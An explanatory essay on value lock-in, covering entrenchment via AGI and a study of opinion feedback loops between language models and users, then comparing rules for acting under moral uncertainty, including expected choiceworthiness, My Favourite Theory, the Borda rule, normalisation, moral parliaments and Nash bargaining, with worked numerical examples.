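Forethought also looks for moral views on which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach. The main candidates set a fairly low ceiling on how much good humanity can add to the universe, and subtract bad things from good ones before applying it. A large, rich civilisation could then make some serious mistakes and still come close to the ceiling. Forethought finds such views implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could take a huge civilisation from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. But rejecting them can mean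 preferring a gamble with a 60% chance of a nearly ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of a future that seems wonderful. Many people will take that as evidence against the stricter views, on which a nearly ideal future is hard to reach.

### How a mistake could last

Societies have corrected some of their mistakes because people die, children disagree with their parents, and rival groups put pressure on one another. Entrenchment weakens these forces, so later generations may have to live with a mistake even after they recognise it. In 1861, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of stopping Southern states from seceding. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out further amendments on the matter, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have opposed the amendment,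 because they should have realised they might be wrong.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that much stronger entrenchment may become possible this century. His case relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. A dominant state could have an AGI enforce its constitution, store copies of the AGI in many places, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers might stop ageing, and people might choose the values of the beings they create. Even a government that was secure for only ten years could use those years to secure the next twenty, and so on. He expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson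 objected to the earlier account in *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks MacAskill confuses a takeover by an immortal power that has stable values with competition that gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover, since nations and firms can last indefinitely while their values change, and immortal beings could compete with each other. Hanson also fears that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause lock-in. The 2025 essay partly answers these objections by adding ways to check and copy values, but someone would still have to gain dominance or hold a secure share of power.

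Beliefs might also become entrenched without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn people's opinions, repeat them to users, and learn from the users again. In its mathematical model, an AI and its users estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. If *N* is the number of participants including the AI, *λ₁* the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *λ₂* the weight each user gives the AI's, the strength of the loop is (*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂*. When this exceeds 1, old opinions gain weight with every round until they overwhelm new evidence, and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The proof doesn't establish how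 far from the truth the group will end up, and people may give an AI less weight as the number of users grows.

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. But the agents followed instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

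Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how diverse the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend also turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

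The researchers call this evidence preliminary and are not sure why diversity dropped. What people type to a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they value, and diversity would also fall if users were learning something true. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The results give some reason to look for such a loop, but they don't show that anyone's values have become locked in.

### Which value should we change?

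Someone could accept that our values probably contain a grave mistake and still have no reason to change any particular one. If we hold values on ten independent issues, and each has a 10% chance of being gravely mistaken, the chance that at least one is gravely mistaken is 65%. But reversing any one of them would probably replace a sound value with a bad one.

Williams accepts that a society that doesn't know what is wrong would be making random changes, as likely to do harm as good. It can guard against some particular errors, as someone does by giving up meat in case animals matter. But it may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, so neither more nor fewer is clearly safer, and money spent on preventing one possible catastrophe is not available for preventing another. It also can't guard against a mistake that nobody has thought of. He concludes that society should put much more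 effort into discovering its mistakes and should stay flexible enough to correct them. He would consider sacrifices on the scale of a war, including more austere lives and less privacy, though he admits that these measures could also be mistakes.

To justify changing a particular value, we need evidence about that value, such as signs that people hold it out of self-interest. Suppose such evidence raised the chance that one of the ten values was gravely wrong from 10% to 60%. The chance of an error somewhere would rise only from 65% to about 85%. But if we knew what to replace the value with, and wrongly keeping it would be as bad as wrongly changing it, changing it would now be the better choice.

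## Averaging the verdicts of rival moral views

Wrongly keeping a value and wrongly changing it are both mistakes, but one is often much worse than the other. An observer then has to consider how much is at stake on each moral view as well as how likely the view is to be correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that she should normally do this by averaging. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. For each option, she weights its choiceworthiness on each view by her credence in that view and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. They call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness.

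### Expected choiceworthiness, step by step

Suppose a society is considering a new value. It can entrench the value so that later generations can hardly remove it, adopt it provisionally, or leave things alone. An observer takes three moral views seriously. On view A the new value is an improvement, on view B it is a minor mistake, and on view C it is a grave one. She gives the views credences that add up to 1, then scores each option on each view, with leaving things alone set at 0.

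| Option | View A (credence 0.45) | View B (credence 0.30) | View C (credence 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench the new value | 10 | −5 | −40 |
| Adopt it provisionally | 6 | −1 | −4 |
| Leave things alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finally she multiplies each score by the credence in that view and adds up each row:

- Entrench: 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × (−5) + 0.25 × (−40) = −7
- Adopt provisionally: 0.45 × 6 + 0.30 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−4) = 1.4
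- Leave alone: 0

Provisional adoption ranks first, although it isn't the best option on any of the three views. If A is correct, entrenchment is better, and if B or C is correct, the society should change nothing. Provisional adoption ranks first because it brings more than half of the benefit on view A and avoids nine tenths of the harm on view C.

MacAskill and colleagues think a rule should allow for this kind of hedge. In one of their examples, Susan must decide how to share a drug between a human and a chimpanzee, and thinks it as likely as not that the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug would be slightly wrong on either view, while each alternative would be right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Susan is certain that splitting the drug is wrong, but it still seems the sensible choice.

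Defenders of averaging mainly argue that people already reason this way about facts. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of a million-dollar device that could deflect an asteroid with a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity. We should obviously build the device, even though we would almost certainly turn out not to need it. The same reasoning can apply to questions that, like moral ones, are not matters of chance. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is 7. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is unsure whether chickens count as persons, and can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat one.

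Averaging is harder to apply than it looks in the table, because the views have to cover every moral question that affects the decision. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns that moral issues interact, so we can't draw a practical conclusion from one issue alone. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.6 that animals count morally, and score giving up meat at 20 if they do and −1 if they don't, which gives an expected score of 11.6. But if animals count, it might also be good to create farm animals that have decent lives, and a society without meat would create fewer of them. If she gives half of her 0.6 to this view, and scores giving up meat at −10 on it, the expected score falls to 2.6.

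### Following the most credible view

A simpler rule is to act on the view one finds most likely. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory, and Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued for it in *In defence of my favourite theory*. View A is the most credible in the table, so under this rule the society should entrench the new value, despite a 0.25 chance that this would be a disaster.

Gustafsson and Torpman argued that their rule leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing the size of a gain on one view with the size of a loss on another. They thought its main rivals either required such comparisons or were vulnerable to moral versions of "money pumps", series of choices that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off.

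The rule depends heavily on how we count moral views. Suppose the observer notices that view A has two slightly different versions, which agree about all three options, and divides her credence evenly between them. Each version now has 0.225, so B becomes the most credible view at 0.30, and under the rule the society should leave things alone. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two versions count as one view only if the person is certain she will never face a situation where they conflict. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have only a tiny credence in their favourite view. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Even if all 98 versions agree about what to do now, she has to follow utilitarianism.

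*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) answers that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, there is a natural way to group views, and My Favourite Theory can use it. This is a fair reply, but a defender would still have to supply the grouping before anyone could apply the rule to a hard case.

We could avoid the question of grouping by choosing the option that is most likely to be right, a rule called My Favourite Option. Under this rule the society should leave things alone, because that has a 0.55 chance of being right and entrenchment has a 0.45 chance. But the answer would be the same even if entrenchment scored 10,000 on view A, because the rule doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

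### Views that only rank the options

Some moral views do not supply the scores that averaging needs. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of them. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

For views that only rank options, they recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. Each view gives an option one point for every option it beats, and we weight the points by credence. On view A, entrenchment gets 2 points, provisional adoption 1 and leaving things alone 0. On B and C the order is reversed. The totals are:

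- Entrench: 0.45 × 2 = 0.9
- Adopt provisionally: 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.0
- Leave alone: 0.55 × 2 = 1.1

The same table supports entrenchment under My Favourite Theory, provisional adoption under expected choiceworthiness, and leaving things alone under the Borda rule.

The case for counting lower places in each view's ranking comes from examples like this one. A judge is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. Her credences are 35% in a view that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit, 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. The Borda rule gives a retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. A retrial seems the best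 choice, since she is certain that it is at least second best.

The Borda rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, which throws away useful information when we have meaningful scores. In the table, provisional adoption is slightly worse than leaving things alone on view B and a good deal better on view A, but the rule counts each difference as one step.

The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the society finds a second way to entrench the value, slightly worse than the first on every view but otherwise the same. The original form of entrenchment now beats three options on view A and one on views B and C. Its total is 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.90, against 1.65 for leaving things alone and 1.55 for provisional adoption, so adding the inferior form has made the original form win.

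### Whether the scores share a scale

Even if every view supplies scores, we may have no way to compare them across views. A view's scores represent the relative sizes of the gaps between options if that view is correct. On view C, entrenchment is worse than leaving things alone by ten times as much as provisional adoption is. Scores of −120, −12 and 0 would express this equally well, and so would −2, −0.2 and 0.

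But any of the three options can come first, depending on how we convert one view's units into another's. If we multiply view C's scores by 3, the expected scores become −27 for entrenchment, −0.6 for provisional adoption and 0 for leaving things alone, so leaving things alone wins. If we instead divide C's original scores by 20, entrenchment wins, with 2.5 to provisional adoption's 2.35.

It is hard to find a conversion that isn't arbitrary. Gustafsson uses the example of total utilitarianism, on which we should increase the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, on which we should increase wellbeing per person. If one unit of average wellbeing matters as much as one unit of total wellbeing, the average view will count for almost nothing. A policy that gives everyone in a population of ten million one extra unit scores ten million on the total view and one on the average view. Any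 other conversion seems to need a justification that neither view provides.

Sepielli once suggested comparing two moral views through the rankings they share. If one gap in value between options is much smaller than another on both views, we might treat each gap as the same size on both and measure everything else against them. He now accepts Toby Ord and Brian Hedden's objection that two views can agree about the order of some options, and about the relative size of the gaps between them, while everything matters more on one view than on the other.

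MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons between views are often meaningful, and that where they aren't, we can still put the views on one scale using a rule called a normalisation. *Moral Uncertainty Tool* (2021), a blog post based on their book, lists four. The first three make one distance the same for every view: from the worst option to the best, from the average to the best, or from the average to the worst. The fourth, variance normalisation, equalises the variance of the views' scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. To do this, we subtract each view's mean from its scores and divide the results by the square root of its variance.

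On view A the scores are 10, 6 and 0, with a mean of 5.33. The squared distances from the mean are about 21.8, 0.4 and 28.4, which average 16.9, and the square root of this is 4.11. Entrenchment therefore scores (10 − 5.33)/4.11, or 1.14. Doing the same for every entry and then weighting by credence gives:

| Option | View A | View B | View C | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench the new value | 1.14 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −0.26 |
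| Adopt it provisionally | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Leave things alone | −1.30 | 0.93 | 0.82 | −0.10 |

Provisional adoption wins again, as it does under the other three normalisations. Multiplying view C's scores by 3 or dividing them by 20 no longer makes any difference.

Normalisation assumes that the decision matters about equally on every view. Entrenchment was minor on view B, at −5, and disastrous on view C, at −40, but after normalisation it scores about −1.4 on both. If the original scores did share a scale, we have lost the information that much more was at stake on view C. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended a similar rule as a way of treating moral theories fairly. Sepielli objects that theories aren't the kind of thing we can treat fairly or unfairly, and that a scale imposed from outside doesn't tell us how the views really compare.

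We could normalise over all possible options instead of the three available ones. A view on which this decision is trivial would then give all three options similar scores. But total utilitarianism sets no upper limit on how good an option can be, so its variance over all possible options is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by giving possible options different weights, a step that Gustafsson considers ad hoc.

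Gustafsson also objects more generally to rules that avoid comparing views, including the one he used to defend. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two views, and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between a cautious option, worth 4 on both views, and a bold option, worth 5 on whichever view the argument favours and 1 on the other.

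If she always follows the more credible view, she will choose the bold option in either case. If the first view is correct, the chance that the new argument favours it is 0.6, so the bold policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the cautious policy is worth 4. The same calculation holds if the second view is correct. Her policy is therefore worse on both views, and showing this doesn't require comparing one view's units with the other's. With only two options, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the normalisations over available options all lead to the bold policy too. She could avoid the bold policy by making a plan in advance and sticking to it, but then she would have to ignore the new argument when it arrived.

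She avoids this trap if she maximises expected choiceworthiness and always converts between the two views at the same rate, even an arbitrary one. Gustafsson concludes that this approach might still be the best. He doesn't think a universal scale of moral value would remove the arbitrariness. Two versions of utilitarianism could rank everything alike while everything matters twice as much on one as on the other, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer either. Others would replace averaging with a model of bargaining between the views, in which each has influence in proportion to her credence in it.

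Provisional adoption ranks first in the table if we multiply view C's scores by any number between 1/15 and 2.4 and leave the other views' scores unchanged. An observer who can defend even a rough comparison of the views' scales may therefore be able to rule out entrenchment.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Under averaging, even a very improbable view can outweigh more credible ones if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the observer also gives a credence of 1 in 10,000 to a religious view on which entrenching the new value would save countless souls. She scores entrenchment at 1,000,000 on this view and the other options at 0. This adds 100 to entrenchment's expected score, raising it from −7 to about 93. Entrenchment now scores highest because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If the stakes were infinite, any credence above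 zero would be enough.

She might also have some credence in a view under which entrenchment would damn as many souls as it would save under the other view. If she found the two views equally likely, they would cancel out, but if she found one slightly more likely, that small difference would settle the decision. Few people could say with any confidence which of the two they found more likely.

Uncertainty about scale can cause the same trouble without any strange religious view. MacAskill notes that when a person is unsure which conversion between views is correct, the one with higher stakes will tend to dominate. Suppose the observer is 99% sure that view C's scores are right as they stand, but thinks there is a 1% chance that they should be a thousand times larger. On average she should multiply them by about 11, so leaving things alone wins by a wide margin. MacAskill finds it somewhat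 plausible that the high-stakes conversion should dominate, but worries about fanaticism when one's credence in it is very small.

She could ignore all views below some minimum credence, but then the result would again depend on how she counted them, since dividing a view into enough versions would push each one below the minimum. Normalising the scores works better. With variance normalisation, the religious view could add no more than about 0.00014 to any option's score. But this also limits the influence of views whose warnings deserve attention, which is like refusing to build the asteroid device because the chance of a collision is small.

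A defender of averaging can point out that maximizing expected value leads to the same problem when only the facts are uncertain. Someone could exploit a person who reasons this way by promising an astronomical reward for a small payment, without mentioning morality. So fanaticism is no special reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty, though this hardly makes the results easier to accept.

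In more ordinary cases, the rule is less extreme than critics fear. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor, and that failing to do so is as wrong as letting a child drown. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the slightest credence in this view does not oblige a person to give, even if giving is never wrong, because if Singer is mistaken she may have good reason to spend the money on herself or her family. They use an estimate that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to pay that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. From this, MacAskill and colleagues infer, very roughly, that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and that someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

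Views with absolute prohibitions are harder to include. Suppose one view holds that entrenching a value violates the rights of future people, and that no benefit could justify this. A finite negative score misrepresents the view, because a large enough benefit on another view would outweigh it. A score of minus infinity represents it better, but then even a one-in-a-billion credence in the view would forbid entrenchment. The Borda rule avoids both results by treating the prohibition as just another place in a ranking, but the view's supporters would reject that too.

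### Uncertainty about the rule

An observer may reasonably be unsure which of these rules to use. Suppose she gives 0.5 credence to expected choiceworthiness, 0.3 to the Borda rule and 0.2 to My Favourite Theory. If she uses the rule she finds most credible, expected choiceworthiness, the society should adopt the value provisionally. But choosing a rule that way applies My Favourite Theory to the rules. If she averages the rules, she has to score how bad it would be to follow the wrong one. She could also be unsure whether to choose one rule or average them, and so on without end.

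MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone is uncertain at every level. Even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it wouldn't follow that she could be uncertain at all of them at once. They also hold that some levels are too high for her to be uncertain at, because human minds are limited and it is already hard to work out what uncertainty at the fourth level would mean. They sketch a procedure in which she moves up until she reaches a level where she isn't uncertain, perhaps because she has never considered it, and follows the rule she finds there. One drawback is that two people with the same credences in moral views could reach different decisions because one had thought about the problem for longer.

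They add that every account of what to do has to stop somewhere. Even a principle that tells people to deal with moral uncertainty however they like applies to people who don't believe it. The regress is also a problem for anyone who thinks choices can be rational, since people can be unsure what makes a choice rational.

### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects this whole approach because he thinks that what we ought to do depends on what is actually right, not on our credences about morality. One of his arguments, as MacAskill and colleagues present it, is that a good person cares about things like other people's suffering, and that caring about "doing the right thing", whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetish.

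MacAskill and colleagues answer that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or amount to free riding. They imagine someone who is sure that compassion is a virtue but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice. Given a choice between the two, she has a reason to choose compassion, and she doesn't need to care about rightness in the abstract. In the same way, an observer who worries that entrenching a value would be cruel need not be making a fetish of morality.

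Weatherson also argues that uncertainty about what is good for us need not change what we do. Bob can visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that appreciating beauty is good for a person in itself. He would lose nothing by visiting, yet Weatherson thinks he makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob would lose time he could spend on something he enjoys. If he had two equally long and tiring routes home, and one passed great architecture, they think he should take that one.

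Weatherson's position is more persuasive when a person's credences are the problem. For a planter in 1750 who was certain that slavery was acceptable, averaging would support keeping slaves, but it would be absurd to say that he ought to keep them. Sepielli makes a similar point about a Nazi who is very confident in his moral views. He concludes that a theory of moral uncertainty should use probabilities that do not depend on how confident anyone is, and that the planter's confidence does not excuse him if it is unreasonable. This improves the theory, but to use it we need to know which credences are reasonable, and people with different moral views will disagree about that.

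Averaging could have led the planter to free his slaves even if he had only a little doubt that slavery was acceptable. Suppose he was 99% confident that it was, and scored keeping his slaves at 5 on that view. If he scored it at −1,000 on the view that slavery was a terrible wrong, the expected score was 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5, and by averaging he should have freed them. But if he had scored the wrong at −100, the expected score would have been about 4, and averaging would have permitted him to keep them.

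## Letting rival moral views bargain

Under averaging, whether the planter should have freed his slaves depended on the score he gave to the wrong of keeping them, although he hardly believed it was wrong. He had no obvious way to choose that score, because it had to be in the units of the view he held. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a method that doesn't convert units between views. They imagine representatives of each view bargaining over what to do, with influence in proportion to the person's credence in that view.

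### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed letting rival moral views bargain in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), a blog post about his work with Toby Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view she takes seriously has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would concede most issues in return for getting their way on the few they think most important, so she might live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and he left most of its rules open.

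Newberry and Ord (2021) set out more of the rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In the simplest version, each percentage point of credence in a moral view gives that view one delegate. Before a vote, delegates may trade their votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.

The observer judging a new value would have a parliament with 45 delegates for view A, 30 for view B and 25 for view C. Entrenchment again scores 10, −5 and −40 on views A, B and C, provisional adoption scores 6, −1 and −4, and leaving things alone scores 0 on all three. If the option with the most votes wins, the delegates for B and C can use their 55 votes to leave things alone, and they have no reason to offer A's delegates anything.

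Newberry and Ord suggest proportional-chances voting to prevent this. Each delegate casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If all the delegates voted for their favourite option, entrenchment would have a 45% chance of winning and leaving things alone a 55% chance. This lottery is worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 on view A, −2.25 on view B and −18 on view C. Provisional adoption is better than the lottery on every view, so all 100 delegates have a reason to agree on it.

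A real lottery could pick an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Bostrom, like Newberry and Ord, has the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that this can go badly wrong. Suppose 66 delegates are divided equally between three versions of a reform that they find almost equally good, and the other 34 want something the 66 consider terrible. In a lottery, the 66 would gain almost nothing by uniting behind one version, so each version gets 22 votes and the option they consider terrible wins with 34.

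It is also hard to tell what the parliament would choose when nobody has specified how each view scores the options. Newberry and Ord describe a diner, Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy them in that order. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs and other vertebrates matters too, 10% that clams' welfare also matters, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. The view she finds most credible favours the pie, while the clams are the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and many would bargain hard against the other dishes, but they admit that the example lacks the detail to settle the matter.

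### What counts as failing to agree

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made the idea more precise by dropping the vote and using bargaining theory, which economists developed to study how people share the gains from cooperation. Each view has one representative. The model needs the credences, the scores of every option on every view, and a "disagreement point", which is the outcome if the representatives fail to agree. A representative accepts an option only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on her view. Among the options that everyone accepts, the solution is the one with the largest weighted Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

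(*u₁*(*x*) − *u₁*(*d*))^*p₁* × (*u₂*(*x*) − *u₂*(*d*))^*p₂* × …

Here *u₁*(*x*) is option *x*'s score on the first view, *u₁*(*d*) is the disagreement point's score on that view, and *p₁* is the credence in that view. Each bracket is therefore the gain from agreement on one view, and the credence in that view determines how much the gain counts. Lotteries between options are also options.

Suppose that if the representatives fail to agree, a lottery weighted by credence picks one of them to decide. The disagreement point is then worth 4.5, −2.25 and −18 to the three views, as in the parliament. B's representative would reject entrenchment, and A's would reject leaving things alone. Provisional adoption improves on these values by 1.5, 1.25 and 14, so its Nash product is 1.5^0.45 × 1.25^0.30 × 14^0.25, or about 2.48. Mixing in a chance of either other option lowers the product, so provisional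 adoption is the bargaining solution.

This result doesn't depend on how we convert one view's units into another's. Multiplying view C's scores by 3 triples every gain on that view, which multiplies every Nash product by 3^0.25 and leaves their order unchanged. Under averaging, the same change made leaving things alone the best option.

But the result does depend on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities: a lottery weighted by credence, an outcome fixed in advance such as doing nothing, and an imaginary outcome that gives each view its worst available score. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to rules of this kind, mentions letting the most credible view decide. For the observer's three options, these give:

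| If the representatives fail to agree | Worth on views A, B and C | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Things stay as they are | 0, 0, 0 | Leave things alone |
| The most credible view decides | 10, −5, −40 | Entrench |
| A lottery weighted by credence picks the view that decides | 4.5, −2.25, −18 | Adopt provisionally |
| Each view gets its worst available score | 0, −5, −40 | Adopt provisionally |

If failure to agree leaves things as they are, the representatives of B and C would lose from any change, so they block it. If failure to agree lets the most credible view decide, A's representative already has the best available outcome and won't accept anything less. The credences and scores are the same in all four rows, yet each of the three options is the solution in at least one.

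Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that no fact can settle which disagreement point is correct, because nobody is really bargaining. They suggest choosing one that makes the theory give satisfactory answers. That may be reasonable for a theory meant to cover many decisions, but someone judging a single value change could use this freedom to get the answer she already preferred.

The existing situation is an appealing disagreement point because it is what would happen if nobody did anything, but it gives every view a veto, however low the credence in it. A planter who was 99% sure that slavery was wrong would have had to keep his slaves if his remaining 1% was in a view that favoured keeping them. It also protects whatever values a society already has. B's and C's representatives would block any move towards entrenching the new value, but if the society had already entrenched it, A's representative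 would block any move away from it. The lottery weighted by credence is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on which values came first.

### Where bargaining and averaging disagree

When there are only two options, and each is best on some view, the representatives have nothing to trade. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the slides for a talk, Greaves imagines someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If she averages across the views, she should probably refrain. With the lottery as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution is for her to eat meat with 90% probability, and it would be the same even if eating meat were as bad as murder on the 10% view.

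This changes when a good compromise is available. Suppose one option is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the disagreement point is each view's worst score, the bargaining solution is the third option whenever the credence in the first view is between 0.3 and 0.7.

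Newberry and Ord go further and argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging would miss. If the third option were worth only 0.4 on both views, averaging could never select it, whatever the credences or the conversion between scales. But a coin toss between the two extreme options would be worth 0.5 on each view, so delegates who judged gambles by their average score would prefer the toss to the third option. They would need some other reason to choose the compromise, such as a dislike of deciding moral questions by chance.

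Bargaining avoids some of the strange results of averaging because it gives little weight to very high stakes. A view doesn't gain influence just because its scores are all enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that this protection is incomplete, however. If failing to agree would be terrible on the more credible view and hardly matter on a view with 1% credence, the more credible view's representative has a weak bargaining position, and the improbable view's representative can still prevail.

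The same feature is a disadvantage when the warning deserves attention. Suppose the observer learns that entrenching the value and adopting it provisionally would both be a thousand times worse on view C than she thought. Provisional adoption is still the solution under the lottery. Anyone who thinks C's scores can be compared with A's, even roughly, will feel that the bargain leaves out something important.

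The model also does no better than averaging with views that lack scores. It requires each view to provide a ranking of gambles and the size of the gaps between options, so views that only rank the options can't take part. Delegates for those views could still vote in a parliament.

### Dividing resources between the views

Another approach gives each view a share of the person's resources to use as its representative thinks best. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* illustrates this with a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a view on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40% in a view on which charities that help future generations are. Many people think she should split her donations 60/40.

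Averaging rarely gives this answer. Suppose each view holds that a dollar to its favourite cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other, and both views' scores are on the same scale. If *h* percent of the money goes to health, the expected score is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*), or 260 + 0.8*h*. This is highest when *h* is 100, so under averaging she should give everything to health.

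Nash bargaining gives 60/40 in this case, whether the disagreement point is the lottery or each view's worst score. But under Nash bargaining, a 60/40 split is no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of sending all the money to health. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to draw lots, and they count this against the model. Lloyd is less sure that the lottery is a bad answer.

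The split also changes if one view is averse to risk. Suppose that, on the view that favours health, the value of health spending rises with the square root of its share. The Nash solution then gives health about 50% if the disagreement point is the lottery and 43% if it is each view's worst score. Under Lloyd's approach, health still starts with 60%, but the representatives may then trade.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) develops a similar approach, in which the representatives receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

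People may favour proportional splitting only because they like to spread their money around. Lloyd mentions that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund do the reverse. He considers this irrational, but says that his own intuition about the banker still seems much more plausible after reflection. Greaves thinks the intuition in favour of hedging is just as strong when only the facts are uncertain, which suggests that it is not specific to morality.

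Dividing resources suits donations better than changes in values, because a country can't entrench a value 45%. Lloyd extends his theory to such cases by adding decision rights that the representatives can buy and sell. Suppose A's representative has the right to decide about the new value. If she chooses provisional adoption over entrenchment, she loses 4 units on A's scale, and C's representative gains 36 on C's. If C's representative owns something that A's would value at more than 4 units, such as money for a cause that A favours, they can make a deal that benefits both. Lloyd argues that a representative who chooses an option others consider harmful gives up the payment they would have made to stop her, so she has a reason to consider the harm.

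That protection depends on how many resources C's representative has to bargain with. If C had a credence of 0.01, she might have too few to prevent a change that was disastrous on her view. Side payments could also reward a representative for threatening to do something harmful that she did not otherwise want to do.

### What changes when only the rule changes

The *Moral Parliament Tool* (2024), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, divides a charitable budget among projects and lets users see how much the choice of rule matters. The user first fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews. Each worldview has settings for which beings matter, whether future individuals count, what makes a life go well, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool describes 19 invented projects in the same terms, along with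 their size and chance of success. It calculates how good each project is on each worldview, then applies the user's chosen rule.

To try it out, the researchers built a parliament that roughly matched a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering and not about creating happiness. The parliament considered nine projects, three each on global health and poverty, animal welfare and global catastrophes. With the same delegates and the same projects, the rules gave very different results:

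| Rule | How the tool applies it | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The worldview with the most delegates decides | Projects against global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | The allocation with the highest credence-weighted score wins | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
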